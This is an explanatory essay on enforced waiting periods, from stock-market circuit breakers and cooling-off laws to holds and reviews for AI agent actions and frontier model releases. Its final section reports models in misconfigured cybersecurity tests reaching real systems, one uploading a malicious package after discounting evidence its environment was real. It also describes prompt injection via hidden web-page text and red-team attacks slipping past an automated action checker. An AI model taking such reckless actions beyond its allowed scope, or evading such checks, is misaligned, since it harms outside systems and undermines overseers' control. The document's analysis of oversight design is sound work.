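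The US had four trading halts in March 2020, during the pandemic and a breakdown of talks between oil producers, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020). Each followed a 7% fall, and none of the falls reached the next trigger, at 13%. The halts didn't end the sell-off, since there were four of them, but the market didn't slide straight to the next trigger as it had in China. This may be because the American triggers are six percentage points apart, while the Chinese ones were two points apart.

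The most recent cases are from South Korea. On 28 July 2026 its main index, the KOSPI, opened 5.26% lower and was down about 8% when the exchange stopped trading. IANS's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026) reports that the index still closed 10.84% down and that the exchange halted trading again the next day. The tenth halt of the year came on 6 November, as investors worried that the US midterm elections would slow the building of AI data centres, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

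Trading was halted on the smaller KOSDAQ market on 15 October, and the market closed more than 7% down. The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026) reports that it was up 5.27% the following afternoon. This rebound doesn't show that the halt calmed the market, because a market this volatile could easily have rebounded without one.

### Stopping only the programs

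South Korea's sidecar is unusual because it delays program trades but lets ordinary investors keep trading. It is meant to stop a sharp move in futures from spreading to shares through automated trading.

Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, counted 49 sidecars (five-minute halts to automated trading) on the KOSPI by late September, compared with 26 in the crisis year of 2008. On both 28 and 29 July, a sidecar paused automated selling, but the market kept falling until the circuit breaker halted all trading. Critics told the Korea Times that orders pile up during the five minutes and flood in afterwards. The US had a similar rule from 1988 until 1999 and scrapped it after the SEC found that such halts could interfere with price-setting.

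The July falls are weak evidence that sidecars are useless, because nobody knows how far prices would have dropped without them. But the falls do suggest that delaying program trades achieves little when people are selling for the same reasons.

### The magnet effect

A trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts. If many traders do this, prices fall faster and the halt becomes more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chinese couples similarly rushed to divorce before the 30-day wait took effect, but in markets the rush itself can trigger the delay.

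*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares two model markets that differ only in whether they have a circuit breaker. Investors in the model trade partly to share risk, and a halt prevents them from adjusting their holdings. Someone who has borrowed to buy shares, for example, would not want to be stuck with them during a halt. As prices approach the trigger, volatility and trading rise sharply, and a further large drop becomes more likely.

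Higher volatility alone can make a halt much more likely. Suppose that a further 2% fall would trigger a halt, that an hour of trading remains, and that prices move at random with a standard deviation of 1% an hour. Then:

chance of a halt = 2 × chance of ending the hour at least 2% lower = 2 × 2.3%, or about 5%

If fear of a halt doubles the standard deviation to 2%, the chance becomes 2 × 15.9%, or about 32%. (These figures are invented, but the formula is the standard one for a random walk.)

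In the model, a halt can leave investors better off if much of the trading is irrational speculation, and worse off if they mostly trade to share risk, according to the 2023 abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). Other waiting periods pose a similar problem because they can help impulsive people but burden those with good reasons to act.

Chen and colleagues report that market data support their predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied stocks nearing the highest price allowed for the day during a market collapse. By one measure, that limit's pull on prices was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of triggering a circuit breaker. But this result comes from a small group of stocks.

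It is hard to establish that fear of a halt speeds up a fall, because a market that reaches its trigger must already have been falling quickly, and a fall caused by worsening news can look much the same. The Korean halt of 6 November began at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after the market opened, following a sharp overnight fall in American technology shares. A rush to sell before the halt may have added to the drop but is very unlikely to have caused most of it. Days when prices nearly reached the trigger and then recovered are just as important for testing the theory, but a study that looks only at halts leaves them out.

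The design of a trading halt may weaken its tendency to pull prices toward the trigger. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows mathematically that a trigger based on volatility attracts prices less than one based on a fixed price. Hong Kong lets trading in a major stock continue for five minutes within a set price range instead of stopping it completely.

### Who gains from a speed bump?

Speed bumps address a different problem. Suppose a market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell, has offered to sell a share for $10.01 when news makes it worth $10.05. The firm's program needs 100 microseconds to withdraw the offer, but a faster trader needs only 60 to accept it. The faster trader gains four cents at the market maker's expense. Kirilenko and colleagues call this "stale quote sniping", and cite Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) among the theorists who have analysed it.

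Market makers recover their losses on such trades by charging other investors more. If a market maker loses four cents a share on five of these trades for every 100 ordinary ones of the same size, it must charge ordinary investors an extra 0.2 cents a share to break even.

A speed bump that delays every message equally does not change which arrives first. If a fast trader's order to accept an offer takes 60 microseconds to reach the exchange and a slower trader's message withdrawing that offer takes 100, a 350-microsecond delay means they arrive after 410 and 450 microseconds. A uniform delay can help if the exchange uses those 350 microseconds to update some offers based on prices from other markets.

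A selective speed bump delays only orders that accept an existing offer. The faster trader's order still takes 410 microseconds, but the market maker can withdraw its offer after 100 microseconds. The market maker gains, and investors do too if competition forces it to offer better prices. However, the market maker could also use the extra time to withdraw its offer when it sees a pension fund buying the same share on another exchange, and the fund would then be unable to buy at the advertised price.

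Kirilenko and colleagues found trading patterns that fit the sniping theory. In the three days before the flash crash, when high-frequency traders were net buyers of E-minis in one second, the price rose in the next and stayed higher for the following 20 seconds. These traders also bought a disproportionate share of the last contracts available before a price rise. But trade times were recorded only to the nearest second, so it's unclear from the data how much of this advantage a delay of a few hundred microseconds would remove.

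Speed bumps may make ordinary trading fairer or cheaper, but they are too short to prevent a flash crash. The 2010 crash developed over about 13 minutes, so a millisecond's delay would hardly have slowed it.

### What can change while a program waits?

A pause doesn't calm a trading program, which will normally place the same orders if it receives the same information five seconds later. A halt therefore helps only if something changes in the meantime, such as other traders' orders, the data or the program's instructions.

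The five-second pause in 2010 was long enough for new buy orders to arrive and for an auction to replace the frantic trading between programs. The regulators' report concluded that such a pause also lets firms reassess their strategies and algorithms reset their parameters. But people can't find a software fault in five seconds, and firms that day also had to work out whether their data were wrong, whether exchanges would cancel trades and whether their systems could handle the volume. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a joint advisory committee to the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

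Longer halts are most useful when there is a mistake to find. FIA, a trade group for the futures industry, lists obviously erroneous orders, large aggressive orders and feedback loops among the problems halts are meant to contain. Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, simulated a price fall caused by erroneous orders. A halt and a limit on how far prices could move worked about equally well when they had the same range and duration. The limit was less effective if it was shorter than the time unfilled orders stayed in the market, presumably because the mistaken orders were still there when it ended.

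A fixed-length halt has the same weakness, because trading normally resumes when the time is up, even if nobody has found the fault. The exchange or the firm can keep the faulty program from restarting only if someone has identified it by then.

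## When is an enforced wait worth its cost?

A trading halt helps only if something changes before it ends. Economists studying roads and forests in the 1970s reached a similar conclusion and explained when a delay can be worthwhile.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that planners make irreversible decisions too often when they replace uncertain future benefits with their averages. This happens even if the planners don't mind risk, because they overlook the chance to learn more before deciding. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

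### Option value

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that people can keep or clear for farming. Clearing is permanent, and nobody yet knows how valuable the forest is. The figures below are invented.

| Choice today | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Keep it for good | 10 | 160 or 20, equally likely | 100 |
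| Keep it now, decide later | 10 | 160 if it proves valuable, otherwise clear it for 100 | 140 |

If the only choices are to clear the forest or keep it forever, clearing wins by 120 to 100. But waiting is better than either, because the owner can find out what the forest is worth and clear it only if the answer is disappointing. The value of that information is the average result of choosing after learning, minus the result of the choice that looks best beforehand:

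(½ × 160 + ½ × 100) − 100 = 30

Waiting costs 10 in lost income during the first period, so the net gain is 20. If the owner learned nothing in the meantime, waiting would lose 10. Fisher (1997) proves in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the value of the information is never negative, but it can easily be smaller than the cost of the delay.

Option value varies a great deal. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what people would pay on average. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very reluctant to shift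 consumption from one period to another.

When people buy a gun or seek a divorce, much of what they don't know is what they will want later. A couple may not know whether they will still want a divorce a month later, though couples who have already lived apart for a year probably do.

Delay can also have irreversible consequences. The OECD points out that waiting for better climate science avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Similarly, a patient who dies during a waiting period for assisted dying loses the option to use it.

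### Why require people to wait?

Option value explains why waiting can be wise, but not why a law should require it. A forest owner who understands the table will wait voluntarily. The case for a mandatory wait depends on people failing to wait when waiting would benefit them.

Projection bias, the tendency to expect current feelings to last, is one reason people might not choose to wait. A furious buyer who expects to stay furious doesn't expect to learn anything by waiting. Loewenstein and colleagues modelled this bias with a dealer whose sales talk creates excitement that fades at a steady rate. The faster it fades, the more people buy something they shouldn't, because their feelings on the day are a worse guide to how they will feel later. Excitement that fades quickly also requires a shorter wait. In the model, customers wouldn't ask for a right to cancel because they don't expect to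 need it, and the dealer prefers a binding contract.

In *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003), the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed a test for such rules, which they called "asymmetric paternalism". A rule is attractive if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and does little harm to everyone else. *Paternalism and Deliberation* argues that waiting periods don't meet this description because they delay everyone, including people who have already thought carefully. A cooling-off right comes closer, since satisfied customers can keep the goods, although through inertia many dissatisfied customers keep them too.

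Waiting periods pass the test to varying degrees. A collector buying a tenth handgun loses little by waiting a few days, but a woman near the legal time limit for an abortion may lose a great deal. Measuring the gains and losses in the same units makes such cases easier to compare.

### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration. It measures harm in days of waiting, so a harm of 1,000 is as bad as 1,000 days of delay.

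| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of requests made in a transient state | 0.05 |
| h | Half-life of that state, in days | 2 |
| H | Harm averted when a wait stops one of these requests | 1,000 |
| s | Share of those people who reach the same end another way | 0.2 |
| c | Cost of each day of waiting | 1 |
| K | Fixed cost of complying, such as a second trip | 1 |
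| T | Length of the wait, in days | To be chosen |

The half-life is the time it takes for half of these people to recover. After two days half of them are still in the transient state, after four days a quarter, and after T days a share of 2^(−T/h). The average net benefit per request is therefore:

p(1 − s)H(1 − 2^(−T/h)) − cT − K

Each extra day prevents less harm than the day before but costs the same. The best wait ends when the next day would cost more than it prevents:

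T = h × log₂[p(1 − s)H × ln 2 / (hc)]

If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, even the first moments of waiting do more harm than they prevent, so the best wait is zero. If it is greater than 1, a wait is worthwhile only if its benefit is at least K.

In the example, p(1 − s)H is 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 40. The number in brackets is about 13.9, so the best wait is 2 × 3.79, about 7.6 days. That wait prevents 37.1 of harm per request and costs 7.6 in delay. Subtracting the delay cost and K leaves a net benefit of 28.5.

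If only one request in 200 comes from someone in a transient state, p is 0.005 and the best wait drops to just under a day. That wait averts 1.11 of harm but loses 0.94 to delay, for a net benefit of 0.17. A fixed cost of 1 turns that into a loss, so having no rule is better. The table shows the net benefit per request for different waits, with K = 1.

| Length of wait | p = 0.05 | p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
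| 1 day | 9.7 | −0.8 |
| 3 days | 21.9 | −1.4 |
| 7.6 days | 28.5 | −4.9 |
| 14 days | 24.7 | −11.0 |
| 30 days | 9.0 | −27.0 |

When a wait is clearly worthwhile, its exact length matters much less than whether to require one at all, though lawmakers argue over three days or seven. In the first column, any wait between 4 and 14 days achieves more than 85% of the maximum. With these figures, a rule's benefits begin to outweigh its burdens when about one request in 133 comes from someone in a transient state.

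Doubling the harm, or doubling the share of impulsive requests, lengthens the best wait by only one half-life. Someone who overestimates the harm tenfold would therefore choose a wait less than seven days too long.

The share p and the harm H affect the result only through their product. If one request in 20,000 were dangerous but the harm were 1,000,000, the best wait would still be 7.6 days. A handgun wait could therefore be justified even if almost every buyer is harmless. But the answer is hard to confirm, because a study would have to detect something that happens once in 20,000 purchases.

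A longer-lasting state can call for a shorter wait. With the other figures unchanged, the best wait is about 15 days when the half-life is 10 days, but only 9 days when the half-life is 20. When the half-life exceeds 28 days, no wait is worthwhile, because too few people recover each day to make up for delaying everyone. For a long depression, treatment is likely to achieve more than a waiting period.

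No study of these laws has measured the half-life directly. A court could estimate it roughly by recording the day each couple withdrew their divorce filing. If most withdrew in the first week, a three-month wait would be hard to defend. Michel and Stenzel suggest that lawmakers could require collecting such data when they introduce a policy.

### What the model leaves out

The model uses one average daily cost for everybody. Suppose that for one request in 100, each day of waiting costs 500, as it might for a woman who urgently needs a gun for protection. The average daily cost would rise from 1 to about 6, and the 7.6-day wait would do more harm than good, with a net loss of about 9 per request. The best wait would then be 2.4 days, with a net benefit of only about 7. A law that could reliably exempt these people could keep the longer wait and most of its benefit, so a good exemption can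 matter more than the length of the wait.

The harm from each extra day of delay can also grow over time. A day's delay that makes someone miss a clinic's time limit is far worse than a day's delay before that point. The formula gives every day the same weight, so the wait it produces can run past such a deadline.

K also understates some losses, because the model assumes that people who have firmly decided will bear K and go ahead. If a second bus fare makes a woman give up an abortion she wanted, she loses much more than the fare. The fall in abortions under two-trip requirements suggests that this loss can be a rule's main effect.

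The half-life applies only to a person's own mood. Pressure from a relative or a violent spouse doesn't fade in the same way. The benefit of a review period depends on how quickly officials work.

Finally, the law itself can change p and s. A longer wait gives people more reason to look for another route, so substitution may rise with T. In the model of Loewenstein and colleagues, projection bias leads a dealer to use more sales talk and charge a higher price. A wait makes that talk less profitable, which could reduce the number of impulsive requests.

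### Should anyone decide this for someone else?

The formula also leaves out the value of deciding for oneself. John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel them. This objection applies to waits meant to protect people from their own choices about sterilisation, divorce or suicide, but not to waits that prevent murder or harmful mergers, because their aim is to protect other people.

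Mill allowed one exception, in a passage that Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2014) quotes. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since "he does not desire to fall into the river". According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, the man's ignorance justifies this temporary restriction.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed a broader version of the idea. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he accepted that the state has good reason to prevent people from harming themselves when their choice is less than substantially voluntary. Defenders of waiting periods can argue that rage or despair makes a choice less voluntary. Gun sellers cannot tell which buyers are in such a state, so a short delay is a way to find out, and anyone who still wants the gun afterward can have it.

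But the bystander knows that the bridge is unsafe and can explain the danger in seconds. If p is 0.05, a waiting period delays 19 people who know what they are doing for each one who doesn't, and it often gives none of them new information. Feinberg's argument also justifies a wait only for as long as it takes to find out whether the choice is voluntary. It gives no reason to delay people who have already shown that their choice is voluntary, such as a couple who separated a year ago. Wright and Ginsburg, in *Behavioral Law and Economics*, object more generally to regulating seemingly irrational behaviour, on grounds of liberty.

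One reply is to count the loss of autonomy as another harm of the wait. In the worked example, this loss would outweigh the benefit only if the average person disliked being compelled more than they would dislike another 28 days of delay. Probably few gun buyers feel that strongly about a week's wait, but some women seeking an abortion may, particularly if they see the rule as an accusation that they haven't thought about their decision. Someone who regards autonomy as a right will reject the calculation, because it would justify making many people give up part of that right to benefit a few.

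People seem reluctant to impose waits on others even when waiting takes no extra time. In *Paternalism and Deliberation*, the gambling experiment always took two days, so a one-day wait before the choice didn't make it longer. Only 38.7% of the rule-makers who could impose the wait did so. Those who didn't may have respected the player's freedom or doubted that waiting would help. Other rule-makers didn't expect players to be significantly happier when they chose a day later.

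### Waits chosen in advance

A person can also choose a wait before they need it. Someone who has survived a suicidal crisis could ask the state to impose a two-week wait on any gun they later try to buy. A gambler could ask a bank to hold large payments to casinos overnight. This largely answers the objection that waiting periods violate autonomy, because the person sets the rule and knows how a delay would burden them.

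It also applies the wait to the people most likely to benefit. If three in ten purchases by people who signed up were made in a crisis, and the other figures in the example stayed the same, the best wait would be almost 13 days. People who hadn't signed up would not have to wait.

When people put their names on a list that makes them wait to buy a gun, the wait must also apply to removing their names. Otherwise, a person in despair could come off the list at the gun counter, with only a form to fill out before buying.

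Voluntary waits will miss many people who need them, because calm people underestimate how strongly they will feel later. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, students who expected to receive a coffee mug predicted that they would sell it for $3.73 on average. Once they had it, they asked for $5.40. The researchers' model of addiction also predicts that people will make unrealistic attempts to quit on days when cravings are weak. People may therefore fail to sign up, or choose a wait that is too short. They also have no warning of a first crisis, and those who intend to hurt someone else have no reason to volunteer.

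A compulsory wait can still give people some of this choice if they can start it early. A woman can sign the American sterilisation form months before her due date, so the 30 days can pass before she could have the operation anyway. A hunter could likewise notify a dealer in August and collect a gun when the season opens. People who plan ahead would then lose almost nothing, while someone who wants a gun immediately would still have to wait. This would make a waiting period much more asymmetric, but it wouldn't help people with a sudden, genuine need.

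## Would waiting periods on AI actions prevent harm?

An AI agent is a program that uses other software to carry out tasks, such as paying an invoice, deleting files, publishing code or submitting a signed form. So far, the companies that make agents mostly decide which of these actions need a person's approval. Governments have focused on the release of new AI models, and some researchers now want companies to wait before using a new model in their own work.

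### Permission for single actions

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Each request delayed the action until the user answered, so the wait had no fixed length.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a second program checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed at systems outside the user's own (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). After a block, the agent tries a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. Anthropic designed the check never to allow some actions, such as sending secret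 data to an outsider. To take one of these actions, the user has to switch auto mode off or run the command personally.

These are product settings, not legal waiting periods, but some existing waits would presumably apply to AI agents too. A British bank that suspects fraud could hold a payment whether the customer or the customer's agent ordered it.

### Waits for new models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order sets up a voluntary review period in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and it rules out compulsory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

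The draft had allowed up to 90 days, which industry representatives said would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The public may still wait longer than 30 days, because general release usually comes after the partners have had the model, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

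The US government has also asked for a stricter delay, although no law required one. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with separate approval for each customer.

OpenAI wants Congress to require a government evaluation before the most capable models are released. Under the proposal, which Khan (2026) examines line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the evaluating agency could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the rule would constrain developers least when the agency was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. Anthropic has proposed letting the government block or reverse a release.

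Other proposals delay a model's use inside the company that built it. They respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei includes such a speed limit among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He recommends that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

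*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ends. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) instead proposes requiring public release during the wait, so that users could discover problems before the model helped build another. Public release would provide far more information, but if the model were dangerous, the public would be exposed to the danger first.

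| Rule | What has to wait | Length | When the time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (voluntary) | Release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days | Developer may release |
| OpenAI's proposal | Public release | Congress would set a deadline | Developer may release |
| Anthropic's own rule | Use in building successors | 14 days | Use may begin |
| Amodei's proposed law | Use in building successors | 60–90 days, or longer if an agency decides | Use may begin |
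| annawang's proposal | All internal use except safety testing | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Use may begin |
| Patel's proposal | Use in building successors | At least 90 days of public use | Use may begin |

Every rule in the table lets the developer go ahead when the waiting period ends, so bad test results make no difference unless the company chooses to stop or someone else has the power to stop it. Under Amodei's principles, the government would have that power over both releases and internal use.

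Reporting deadlines differ from waiting periods because they start after something has gone wrong, so they delay no action. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if it involves death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours, The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws require a report about each new model, but a developer can publish the report when it releases the model, as the National Law Review and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explain.

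### Who cools off?

During a pause, the person who instructed an AI agent may calm down, although the agent itself, like a trading program, does not. For example, a manager who is furious with a colleague can tell an agent to delete their shared project. Doing this by hand would have taken the manager an hour, which left time to reconsider, but the agent can finish in seconds. A waiting period can restore that time, but only if the manager, rather than the agent, has to confirm the instruction afterwards.

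Misleading text, such as instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page, can put an AI agent in something like a temporary state. Waiting doesn't remove the text from the agent's record of the task. A second program that hasn't read the page may detect that the requested action doesn't match what the user wanted, and it can do so immediately.

New information can help software as much as it helps people. For example, before Claude Code runs a command that could discard unsaved work, its checking program looks for any such work. The check takes moments, and waiting a day would add nothing. Testing a new model takes longer. annawang argues that this wait should grow over time because more capable models have problems that short tests can miss, such as those that arise in long tasks or when many agents work together.

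Letting people cancel an action afterwards can also work for AI, as long as someone notices the mistake and can still reverse it. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't make a password secret again once its agent has published it. A notification doesn't help if nobody reads it, just as a right to cancel doesn't help a buyer who has doubts but never sends the form.

Waiting periods that deter people through inconvenience are unlikely to deter AI agents. Two-trip requirements for abortion seem to deter women mainly because the second trip takes time and money. An agent can file a request and do other work during a two-week wait without losing money or working time. It can also file many requests in advance for actions it might never need, so that the wait is already over if it does need one. Limiting the number of pending requests would make this harder.

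Waiting is expensive for companies, though, because a frontier model earns nothing while its owner can't use it, and it may lose its lead. A review period for new models could therefore discourage risky projects before they start, as merger review seems to do. This would depend on companies expecting someone to object, and they are less likely to expect that if the reviewer can't block anything.

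### Do people still read the requests?

Review works only if someone examines the request. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. This doesn't necessarily mean they are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

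Anthropic also reports that people caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. Requiring human approval of every request as well would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where their own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and benefits if people accept fewer interruptions. But its data on real use show a similar pattern. In another case of substitution, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off, and nearly half of the users of the text-based version had written rules allowing broad classes of commands without a prompt.

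Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many of those plans may have been rejected because of a change of taste rather than a concern about safety, but the rejections show that users read the plans. Asking once about a whole plan may therefore protect people better than asking 50 times about its steps. The experiment didn't test whether people would have read more carefully if they had been forced to wait before they could click "approve".

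### A queue of 12,000 requests

Even attentive reviewers can run out of time. Suppose a company's agents make 12,000 requests a day, a careful check takes three minutes, and ten reviewers each have six hours a day for the job. They have 3,600 minutes, but the checks need 36,000:

share unread = 1 − (3,600 / 36,000) = 90%

If reviewers read only a tenth of the agents' requests, the other nine tenths either lapse, which stops that work, or go ahead unchecked. A longer wait doesn't help if reviewers can't keep up, which is also true of gun background checks.

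Suppose that ten of the 12,000 requests are dangerous. Suppose also that a careful check catches all of them, a hurried check catches 5%, as in the long sessions of Anthropic's experiment, and an automated check catches 89% but wrongly stops 1% of safe requests. The table compares three ways to use the reviewers under these assumptions.

| Method | Requests that people look at | Dangerous requests stopped, out of 10 |
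|---|---|---|
| Check a random tenth carefully | 1,200 | 1 |
| Glance at all of them for 18 seconds each | 12,000 | 0.5 |
| Check carefully what the program stops | about 129 | 8.9 |

The last method takes about six and a half hours, slightly more than one reviewer's day. It still lets through about one dangerous request a day, and attackers could design requests to fool the program. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried this against Anthropic's check. The check missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

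The company could assign the remaining reviewers to irreversible actions. If large payments, permanent deletions and public releases totaled 40 a day, four people could split them and spend half an hour on each. A hold makes sense for these requests, which should lapse if nobody approves them. A program can handle most of the other 11,960 requests in seconds.

### The malicious package

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, and the company had disclosed a fourth by September. In one of the four, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a package of harmful code to a public repository where programmers get software.

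*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers models whose instructions described a simulation, but which had been left connected to the internet by a configuration mistake. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

A waiting period before the model's release would not have prevented the upload, because the upload happened during the kind of testing that such a period is meant to allow. More days of testing on the same faulty set-up would have created more opportunities for harm. Requiring a tester to approve each action might not have helped either, because a tester who also believed the environment was simulated could have seen a malicious upload as a normal part of the exercise.

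The most useful delay would have been a hold on anything leaving the test environment, with each request expiring unless someone outside the test approved it. Nothing should leave a sealed test, so even one request would show that the seal had failed, and the reviewer wouldn't have to judge whether the code was dangerous. A separate team should run the hold, because whoever made the configuration mistake could also have set up the hold wrongly.

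Reviewing whole test runs is much slower. Anthropic's July investigation covered 141,006 runs and found six involved in the first three incidents, according to company figures quoted by Willison (2026). At five minutes a run, one person would need about seven years of full-time work to read them all.

The repository could also hold each new package for a day before anyone could download it. This would protect users from human attackers as well, but only if someone or something scanned the package in that time. A hold would delay urgent software fixes. Removing a bad package later is less disruptive, but it doesn't help people who have already installed it.

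A 15-day reporting deadline would have come too late, because such a limit does little until someone knows there is an incident to report. Willison notes that the earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and that Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI revealed a similar incident in July.

### How much does a 60-day wait slow AI research?

Anthropic's new 14-day rule, unlike a hold on a package, is meant to slow AI progress. Amodei describes the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", as quoted in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The wait slows progress even if nobody examines the model, so it is closer to the trading halt that interrupted a feedback loop in 2010 than to a review.

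The wait costs less time than its length suggests, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose that building the next model takes 90 days with the old model's help, but only 45 with the new one. During a 60-day wait, the old model gets the researchers two thirds of the way, and the new one completes the rest in 15 days. The job takes 75 days instead of 45, so the wait costs 30 days. If the new model works s times as fast as the old one:

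time lost = length of the wait × (1 − 1/s)

This holds as long as the old model would need longer than the wait to finish the job. A 60-day wait delays the job by ten days if the new model is 20% faster, and by 48 days if it is five times as fast. The wait therefore has the most effect when self-improvement is fastest, which is when supporters of waiting periods most want to slow it down.

The delays add up over several generations of models. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland (2026) estimates the effect on earlier milestones in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A wait of 60 to 90 days would, by his estimate, delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about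 two and four weeks, respectively.

Both estimates come from models by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland also says they are very uncertain. They assume that the wait applies to every small improvement; if it didn't, a company could avoid it by releasing many slightly better versions. The proposal by annawang tries to prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up.

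The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses a much longer delay, under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. Another option is to limit how much computing power companies may use to make their models more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider such a cap about as good as a delay, or slightly better. They would prefer both, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay has more effect in the long run.

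The benefit of a waiting period also depends on how people use it. Anthropic separately postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times, this let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Its main benefit may therefore be the repairs, which a company willing to pay for them could also make without a wait.

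### Urgent uses and rivals who don't wait

Delay can be dangerous in cyber defence. If harmful software doubles the number of infected computers every hour, an agent that waits eight hours for permission will face 256 infected computers instead of one. A sensible rule would let the agent disconnect a computer at once, since someone can reconnect it later, but make it wait before erasing the disk.

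New models raise the same problem, because a company might have trained a model that could stop an ongoing attack but still have to wait weeks before using it. annawang would let the auditor release one named version early for a specific emergency, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the decision. This is safer than letting the company declare its own emergency, for much the same reason that the sterilisation rule doesn't let doctors waive the wait at their discretion.

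Competition between companies is a harder problem. The Straits Times interprets Anthropic's choice of 14 days as a sign of competitive pressure, although its chief executive recommends at least 60. A law could make every American company wait the same length of time, but research could then move ahead in other countries, just as gun buyers can cross a state line to avoid a waiting period.

Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause research and seek an international agreement. If China refuses, he wants the United States to resume as slowly as it can.

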